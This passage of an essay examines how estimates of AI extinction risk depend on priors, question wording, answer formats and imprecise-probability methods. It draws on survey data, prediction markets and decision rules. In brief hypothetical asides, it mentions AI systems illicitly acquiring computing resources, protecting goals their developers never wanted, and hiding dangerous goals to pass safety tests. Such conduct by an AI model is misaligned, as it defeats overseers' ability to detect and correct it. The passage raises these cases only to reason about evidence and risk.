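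The essay also makes an argument about existential catastrophe, a broader category than AI extinction that many people define as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm in a limited time that a loss is permanent, since recovery might come later, so anyone who estimates the probability of existential catastrophe has to use a rule that misclassifies some futures. AI extinction is better defined because the last human dies at a particular time.

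The essay's central claim about safe years, that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out our priors, is too strong. A theory that puts the risk at 1% a year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so that record would almost rule out the theory, if we set aside the selection effect on survivors. The claim does hold for theories that put the danger at a threshold nobody has reached yet, which is what most serious pessimists believe.

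One reader objected that the everyday world contains far more information about AI than a tally of safe years, enough to correct anyone's prior. The author replied that the amount of information doesn't matter if none of it favors one theory over another. If an optimistic and a pessimistic theory predict everything seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 by definition.

The reply is valid for theories adjusted to fit the record, although description-length priors give such theories lower probability because each added exception lengthens the program. But theories stated in advance can fail. Many researchers wrongly expected networks with more parameters than data to overfit, and the coin experiment refuted the view that training always instils the intended goal. Neither result shows directly how a superintelligent system would behave, but both bear on claims that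 optimists and pessimists use as premises, so the likelihood ratio cannot be exactly 1. The evidence may still be too weak to bring the two sides to agreement.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. Its example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. Another could be a model caught protecting a goal its developers never wanted. Suppose both camps agree that such a case is six times as probable if the pessimistic theory is true as if it is false. One clear case would raise a 10% credence in that theory to 40%, and a 1% credence to 6%. Five independent cases would raise both above 98%. The factor of six would have to come from experiments on how training shapes goals, since counting the possible goals would not provide it.

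## How the listing of outcomes changes people's estimates

Psychologists have found that people who estimate a probability often start by giving equal shares to the outcomes they are shown, and then adjust too little. Forecasters who give a probability of AI extinction seem to rely on judgment instead of an ignorance prior, but some of this expert judgment may be the principle of indifference applied to whatever outcomes the questionnaire listed.

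### Support theory

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support $s$, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that description $A$ is true rather than $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

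If we split $A$ into named parts, the parts together usually have more support than $A$ had alone, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. The same event then seems more probable.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. The average answer for natural causes was 58%. The separate answers for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the question named accidents and homicide. About 92% of deaths actually had natural causes, so the more detailed list made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

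People may give a higher probability of extinction from AI when a questionnaire mentions engineered diseases, automated wars and collapsing food supplies than when it mentions only "extinction". They may give a lower probability when it lists several ways to survive, and neither estimate is necessarily more accurate.

### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) showed that the wording of a question can change the starting point of people's estimates even if it gives them no new possibilities to think about. They asked some people how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and so an ignorance prior of 1/2. They asked others how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and a prior of 1/7. Both questions concern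 the same event, but in four studies people's answers leaned towards whichever prior the wording suggested.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. They called the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker and depended more on context than in the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect is probably real, but its size in one setting does not reliably predict its size in another.

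A simple model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* adds a term for the evidence to a term for equal shares. We can write it as

$$P=\frac{w}{n}+(1-w)\,s$$

where $n$ is the number of outcomes on the list, $s$ is now the probability that the person's evidence alone would suggest, and $w$ is the weight on equal shares. Suppose the evidence suggests 2% and the weight is 20%. The person will answer 11.6% if the question suggests two outcomes, 5.6% if it lists five and 2.6% if it lists twenty.

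Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, tested a procedure that professional analysts commonly use, in which an expert assigns probabilities to a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Across five studies, people's answers were biased towards giving each listed outcome the same probability. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, but the bias persisted even among leading experts in decision analysis, whose field had developed the procedure. Fox and Clemen also found that the kind of explanation support theory offers, that named events come to mind more easily, could not fully account for the results.

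Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) examined how learning affects the pull toward equal shares. They showed people a sequence of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some colours and shapes appeared more often than others, then asked how likely each colour or shape was. The answers fell between the frequencies people had seen and an equal share for each possible value. People who were more confident in what they had learned relied less on equal shares, except when the experimenters made the list of values especially prominent. The list affected people when they gave their answers, even if they hadn't had it in mind while watching the objects.

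*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities instead of single estimates. These ranges still depended on how the outcomes were listed.

The same bias appears in prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Fox and Thomas Langer (2013) divided the same range of results in different ways, in a two-hour laboratory experiment and in another lasting several weeks on basketball and World Cup football. In both, prices leaned towards an equal share for each listed outcome. The researchers found a similar pattern in existing markets for economic statistics and horse races. Traders who spot such a bias can profit by betting against it, but these traders did not remove it.

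### Percentages and odds

The largest shift in estimates of AI extinction came from a change in the answer format. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who published the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), also surveyed 912 college graduates. They first asked for percentages. In a follow-up, they showed the same group ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

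| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second set of answers implies that a random newborn is three times as likely to become president as AI is to wipe out humanity. Nobody can coherently believe this and also give AI extinction a 2% chance.

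The list of outcomes was the same both times, so partition dependence can't explain this result. It looks more like Bertrand's paradox. On a percentage scale, whole numbers are the easy answers, and 1% already seems small. Odds make it natural to think in factors of ten, and the examples gave people a sense of how small a probability can be. Because the format and the examples changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

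The experiment tested only the graduates. AI experts and superforecasters might be less sensitive to the format, since many of them already had a view and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 600, and the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% both came from the percentage format.

### Wording in the surveys of AI researchers

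*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the 2023 researcher survey. Each participant received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, a wider event than extinction caused by AI.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
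| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes one way the event in the first could happen, so the second event can't be more probable. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, as in the smaller 2022 survey. Support theory could explain this, since mentioning loss of control gives people a concrete way to imagine the disaster.

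Almost all participants also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, although this outcome is at least as broad as the one in the first row of the table and participants were told to assume that such machines would exist. An equal split would give each outcome 20% on this question and 50% on a question about whether one event will happen, so partition dependence predicts a difference in this direction.

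If both questions had concerned the same event, the simple model would explain the two means with a 24% weight on equal shares and an evidence-based estimate of 5.5%. But that weight can't apply to everyone, because it would make 12% the lowest possible answer to the first question, and half of the respondents answered 5% or less. The two medians were the same, so the higher mean comes from people who gave large numbers, some of whom may have been unsure what to say.

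Wording had a large effect on predicted dates too. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the corresponding date for every occupation at 2116. The questions also differed in other ways, since the one about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In a cleaner comparison, using only the question about tasks, Grace and colleagues got an answer 17 years away when they asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, but answers implying a date 34 years away when they asked for the chance by given years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the first survey of this series also treated these logically equivalent questions as different.

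Grace and colleagues didn't know which form of the questionnaire was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. This is a sensible compromise, but it applies the principle of indifference to the two forms.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace (2025) argues that the finding on extinction is robust because four versions of the question gave medians of 5% or 10%. She adds that researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond. But all four versions asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show that people would give similar estimates if asked for odds. And if people who have hardly considered a question give the same median as everyone else, respondents may partly be choosing a percentage that feels suitably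 small.

A newer survey doesn't settle this. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard answered a version of the first question by choosing from ranges. Their median answer before the event was 40–60%, far above the researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, their question had an extra qualification about AI development being "unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

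### Three scenarios for 2030

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) raises a similar objection to a question that offered only slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the slow scenario included systems that could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. Panelists who expected less progress had no separate option.

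One of the panel report's writers replied that the question was only which scenario matched reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. This is a reasonable defence of a short list, but respondents may still have been drawn towards giving each scenario a probability of one third, and measuring that pull would take more than one version of the question. The writer agreed that framing matters and said that the institute was adding tests of it to the panel's surveys.

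The same exchange led the institute to correct the wording of its report. The panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the report had presented the average predictions, such as 23% for rapid progress, as probabilities. But someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it both answer 30%, so the answer doesn't show how sure each person is.

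### Yudkowsky's prediction market

Yudkowsky, the writer who described the space of possible minds, set up a play-money market on Manifold on the question "If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?" Its options include 15 stories, labelled A to O, such as worldwide coordination to delay AI, or AI systems that successfully do the work of aligning other AI systems. Another option is a joke that if you split the good outcomes into many categories, "Reality is very impressed with how disjunctive this sounds" and gives them more probability. At one point traders priced this option at 3%. It stood at 1% in Manifold's duplicate of the market, where traders could also bet against an option.

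In a note below the question, Yudkowsky explains the joke, which is that listing many ways for things to go well, while leaving the bad outcomes as a single item, makes people give more probability to the good ones. He adds that you can also make an outcome seem very unlikely by breaking it into many steps that must all happen and asking for the probability of each. The argument that humanity is destroyed only if four survival stories all fail has this form, so it may make destruction seem too unlikely.

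The simple model gives a rough size for the trick's effect. Suppose a person's evidence suggests a 10% chance of a bad outcome, and the person puts 20% weight on equal shares. The person's estimate of that chance would be about 9% if the list has 15 good outcomes and one bad one, and about 27% if it has 15 bad outcomes and one good one.

The prices in Yudkowsky's market can't show this effect on the risk itself, because every option assumes a good outcome. A version of *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* with options written by users shows how much depends on who writes the list. Its two leading answers at one point were a "truth economy", at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%. Krantz, a trader who promotes the truth economy, wrote in the comments on the original market that he bets mainly to convey information to influential people, so such prices are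 weak evidence about the future of AI.

Another trader replied to Yudkowsky that good outcomes really are "even more disjunctive" than his list implies, meaning that they can come about in even more ways. That may be true, and the bias created by listing outcomes is not evidence against it. An outcome that can come about in many ways may well be probable, but only if those ways have substantial probabilities.

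### Distorted numbers and empty numbers

These experiments show that people's estimates partly reflect the questionnaire, but not that the estimates contain no information. In See and colleagues' experiments, people's answers depended on the frequencies they had seen as well as the length of the list, and Fox and Clemen found that knowledge reduced the bias. Even the college graduates' answers kept some of their structure. Their median for AI extinction was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they used percentages and 50% when they used odds, although both medians were more than half a million times lower with odds.

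Because the format of a question can change the level of people's estimates, comparisons between answers to the same question are more trustworthy than the level of any one answer. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same format, so the eightfold difference between their medians must come partly from who they were and what they believed. But choosing a policy that depends on whether the risk is 3% or 0.003% requires knowing the level, which these comparisons don't provide.

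Knowledge is also harder to acquire here than in the laboratory. See and colleagues' participants watched the colours and shapes appear, but nobody can watch a series of extinctions caused by AI. A forecaster with a detailed causal view of the risk might still resist the list's influence, but one without such a view has little else to rely on. If a government averaged an expert panel's estimate with a figure from the principle of indifference, hoping to combine two independent grounds, it would count some of the same ignorance twice, because the panel's estimate would already partly reflect the list.

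## Expressing ignorance as a range instead of one number

The principle of indifference, maximum entropy and Laplace's rule of succession each turn ignorance into a single probability. Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that this step causes the paradoxes. He regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude, since someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should believe in both equally. Contradictions arise only when we add that equal belief must mean equal probability.

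### Why no probability expresses complete ignorance

Norton argues that when someone knows nothing about a subject, it should make no difference how finely we divide the outcomes. A person who has no idea which of A, B and C will happen has no better idea whether "A or B" will happen than whether A will. Replacing a statement with its negation should make no difference either. Norton imagines a coded message and two code books. The number 6 stands for "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other. A reader who knew nothing about whether "sea" was true would believe message 6 to the same degree with either book.

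Suppose this degree of belief were a probability $i$. Since A and B exclude each other, the two requirements give

$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)\;\Rightarrow\; i=2i\;\Rightarrow\; i=0,\qquad P(\text{not }A)=1-P(A)\;\Rightarrow\; i=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

No single probability can express complete ignorance. For AI, complete ignorance would mean believing equally strongly that AI wipes out humanity with an engineered disease, that it wipes out humanity in any way at all, and that it never does.

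Norton uses descriptions that are exact mirror images to answer the objection that a list of two outcomes and a list of three really are different, so indifference may apply to only one of them. Take an unknown quantity $x$ between 0 and 1. We could describe it by $1-x$ instead, and applying that formula twice returns $x$, so neither description is special. If switching descriptions makes no difference, $x$ is as likely to be below 0.5 as above. But $1-\sqrt{2x-x^2}$ also lies between 0 and 1, and applying that formula twice also returns $x$. By the same reasoning, $x$ is as likely to be below 0.29 as above. Both can be true only if there is no probability between 0.29 and 0.5. Repeating the comparison at other points removes the probability everywhere else.

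Norton concludes that complete ignorance is a distinct state, in which every statement that logic neither proves nor refutes gets the same degree of belief, and that this degree is not a number. The proposal is consistent but of little use, because someone in this state can't call extinction caused by AI more credible than extinction caused by AI on a Tuesday. Norton also mentions an alternative by the philosopher Ben Eva, which does not compare mutually exclusive outcomes but still allows a whole to have more support than its parts.

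### Sets of probabilities

Other philosophers and statisticians still use probabilities but don't require a single one for each event. They represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. Each member updates on new evidence in the ordinary way. The range for an event runs from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest.

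If the committee contains every possible probability function, then every open statement, its negation and its parts all have a range from 0 to 1. The range therefore passes both of Norton's tests.

Ranges can also express how much someone knows. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and another holds 100 marbles that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The principle of indifference assigns a probability of 1/2 to drawing a black marble from either urn. Someone using ranges can assign exactly 1/2 for the first urn and 0 to 1 for the second.

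The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the distinction between known and unknown odds affects choices. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they consider red more probable. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices. A person who assigns red a probability of 1/3 and blue a range from 0 to 2/3 can explain both as a preference for known odds.

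### A rule that ignores the partition

The statistician Walley (1996) wanted a way to predict the colour of the next marble from a bag when nobody knows which colours it contains. He required that the prediction not depend on how we list the possible colours. His solution is the imprecise Dirichlet model. If an event has happened $a$ times in $n$ observations, its probability next time lies in the range

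$$\frac{a}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{a+s}{n+s}$$

Here $s$ is the total number of imaginary observations. Laplace's rule also adds imaginary observations, one for each outcome on the list. Walley fixes the total and considers every way of dividing it among the outcomes. (Each division corresponds to one Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for unknown proportions.) At the lower end of the range, none of the imaginary observations is the event, and at the upper end all of them are. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that merging two outcomes only adds their shares, so the total stays at $s$ and the range does not change.

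Suppose we have drawn six marbles and one was red. With $s=2$, the probability that the next one is red lies between 12.5% and 37.5%, however many colours we list. Laplace's rule gives 25% if the list is "red" and "not red", and 12% if it has 11 colours.

Before any observations, Walley's range is 0 to 1. Its width halves after $s$ observations, so a larger $s$ makes the rule more cautious. Bernard suggests setting $s$ to 1 or 2, partly so that the range includes the results of several standard ignorance priors. The range also distinguishes no evidence from balanced evidence. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, with $s=1$, it runs from 49.8% to 50.2%, whereas a symmetrical prior gives 50% both before and after the tosses.

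For an event that has never happened, $a$ is 0 and the range is

$$0\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{s}{n+s}$$

Splitting AI extinction into ten ways it could happen does not raise the upper end of the range. With $s=1$, the length of a trial makes no difference either, because the upper end for the next $m$ years is $m/(n+m)$, and counting in months multiplies both $m$ and $n$ by 12.

| Counting from | Next year ($s=1$) | Next 100 years ($s=1$) | Next 100 years ($s=2$) |
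|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0 to 1.4% | 0 to 59% | 0 to 83% |
| Late 2022 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 96% | 0 to 99.8% |
| The origin of our species | 0 to 0.0003% | 0 to 0.03% | 0 to 0.07% |

Walley's rule thus solves the problem of the list but not that of the starting date. Like Laplace's rule, it assumes a constant risk. Because it counts only extinctions, the lower end of its range stays at 0 until one occurs.

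### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a related method to policymakers. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability mixes the two. The report uses two measures from Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

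Lohn gives the example of a die when we have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because we know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The difference of 3/6 is our ignorance. Lohn also gives 1/3 as a reasonable estimate of the probability, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

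Someone who applied the principle of indifference to the unseen sides would treat each as equally likely to be starred or blank, and would get

$$\frac{1+3\times\frac{1}{2}}{6}=\frac{5}{12}\approx 42\%$$

If an unseen side might also carry some other symbol, dividing the probability equally among the three possibilities would give 1/3. Belief and plausibility stay at 1/6 and 4/6 in either case.

Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how certain they are that the risk will occur and, separately, how certain they are that it will not. Preferably, policymakers would phrase these two questions in terms of how strong the evidence is for and against the risk occurring.

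The answers could show what people disagree about. Lohn uses the concerned and skeptical forecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, who put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and 0.1% respectively. Both groups might have a belief of only 0.05%, but the strength of their evidence against catastrophe might be about 50% for the skeptics and only 0.15% for the concerned group. Plausibility would then be about 50% for the skeptics and 99.85% for the concerned group. The groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it, though nobody knows whether this is so because the forecasters weren't asked.

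Lohn gets from these figures to 25% and 0.1% by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. The same method gives 1/3 for the die. Splitting the ignorance equally instead gives 5/12 for the die, about 50% for the concerned group and about 25% for the skeptics. So a person can state belief and plausibility without choosing a partition, but has to choose how to treat the ignorance to turn them back into a probability.

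Combining experts' views also requires choices. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the standard rule gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If each expert instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% in this second case. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and grants that these numbers are as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as probabilities are.

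Lohn also expects that high plausibility may lead governments to act more aggressively. Governments should be careful about responding this way, because plausibility is high for any disaster that nobody has found evidence against, including ones that nobody has studied.

### Ranges that never narrow

When complete ignorance is expressed as a range from 0 to 1, it can be impossible for evidence to narrow that range. Suppose a committee holds every possible opinion about a coin of unknown bias, and the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. One member, whose initial opinion was as firm as if it rested on 99,900 heads in 100,000 flips, still gives the next flip a 99.4% chance of heads. Other members are even more stubborn, in both directions, so the committee's range remains 0 to 1.

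The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result. In his view, someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the flips should change their opinion. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, thinks the problem is too widespread to accept. If people may exclude only the opinions that their evidence rules out, they must start with a range of 0% to 100% for nearly every statement, and almost none of their beliefs could ever become more precise. Joyce had mentioned excluding members whose initial opinions are extreme as a possible remedy, but Vallinder proves that this fails. If the range starts at 10% to 90%, it still includes everything in between after any number of flips.

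Walley replied that a trivial starting point naturally gives trivial results, but that evidence can narrow sets that assume slightly more. His own model limits every prior in the set to the weight of $s$ imaginary observations, so 1,000 flips outweigh any of them, and with $s=2$ the range narrows to between 49.9% and 50.1%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem. This is a good answer for coins, but the limit on the weight of each prior does not follow from ignorance. Vallinder concludes that the choice of the initial set must be largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage of using a set instead of a single prior.

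### Evidence that widens a range

In a puzzle that the philosopher Roger White published in 2010, you know nothing about a statement, so your credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether it is true writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and covers the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. The range would have been the same if the negation had landed facing up.

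Philosophers call this widening "dilation". White objected that you knew before the toss that you would end up with the wide range, so you should have had it all along. Topey agrees in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account conflicts with the principle that present credences should match expected future ones.

Defenders answer that every committee member obeys that principle. A member who gives the statement a probability of 0.8 is equally likely to end up with a credence in heads of 0.8 or 0.2, which average 1/2. The two wide ranges look alike, but members who think heads likely in one think it unlikely in the other.

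Dilation also seems reasonable when nobody knows what a piece of evidence means. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and it then passes a safety test. If the test works, a dangerous model might be a third as likely to pass as a safe one. If dangerous models are good at hiding their goals, one might be three times as likely to pass as a safe one. The chance that the model is dangerous now ranges from 3.6% to 25%. The wider range accurately describes the situation, though it weakens the usual assumption that free information is always worth having.

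### Bets that seem to reveal a number

Walley argues that a person can have one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it. Suppose a ticket is worth a dollar if a coin lands heads. Someone whose range for heads is 30% to 60% will buy the ticket for 30 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. Walley is answering the argument that choices between bets reveal a single number even in people who say they have none, since someone who will pay at most 40 cents for the ticket seems to have a credence of 40%.

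A person forced to choose in that gap will choose something, but the choice does not show that they have a precise credence. Someone who considered two options exactly equal would switch for one extra cent, while someone who is undecided might not.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder problem with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. If the probability of heads is given as the range 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$10 and $15, so it seems reasonable to refuse either. But anyone who refuses both gives up the $5 they would be certain to gain by taking both. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with ranges could forbid refusing both, and that rational credences must therefore be single numbers.

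Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga had not established this, because one kind of rule does forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged the point in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele observe that this rule has odd consequences elsewhere, and they think it is acceptable for a rule merely to permit refusing both. Even if their defence succeeds, a government that uses a range and takes decisions one at a time could pass up a guaranteed benefit.

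### What a government could conclude from a range

Suppose a government accepts that the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 lies between 0.25% and 12%, the range of the middle half of the experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament. If a proposed law would halve the risk, and we count extinction as a loss of 100 units, the law's expected benefit is between 0.125 and 6 units. Whether the government should pass the law depends on its cost.

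| Cost of the law | If the risk is 0.25% | If the risk is 12% | Worst-case rule | Smallest-regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 1 unit | reject | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 units | reject | pass | pass | reject |
| 10 units | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The government can pass the cheapest law and reject the most expensive one without deciding which probability in the range is correct. If two laws cost the same, it can also prefer the one that reduces the risk more.

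Deciding whether to pass the laws that cost 1 and 4 units requires a further rule. The worst-case rule uses the least favourable probability in the range, here 12%. At that probability, the expected loss for the law that costs 4 units is 10 with the law and 12 without it, so the rule favours passing it. The smallest-regret rule favours the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the better choice is smaller. Passing this law could waste up to 3.875 units and rejecting it could forgo up to 2, so the rule favours rejecting it. A more permissive rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any choice that is best for at least one probability in the range, so it allows either passing or rejecting the law. Maximum entropy would select one probability from the range, but which one depends on the list of outcomes.

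A government that claimed complete ignorance would use a range of 0 to 1, which puts the law's benefit between 0 and 50 units. It could not tell whether any law that cost less than 50 units was worth passing. Walley's ranges also start at 0, so a government using them could conclude that a law is too expensive but never that it is worth its cost. In the example, the cheapest law is justified only because the range starts at 0.25%, a figure that comes from expert judgment.
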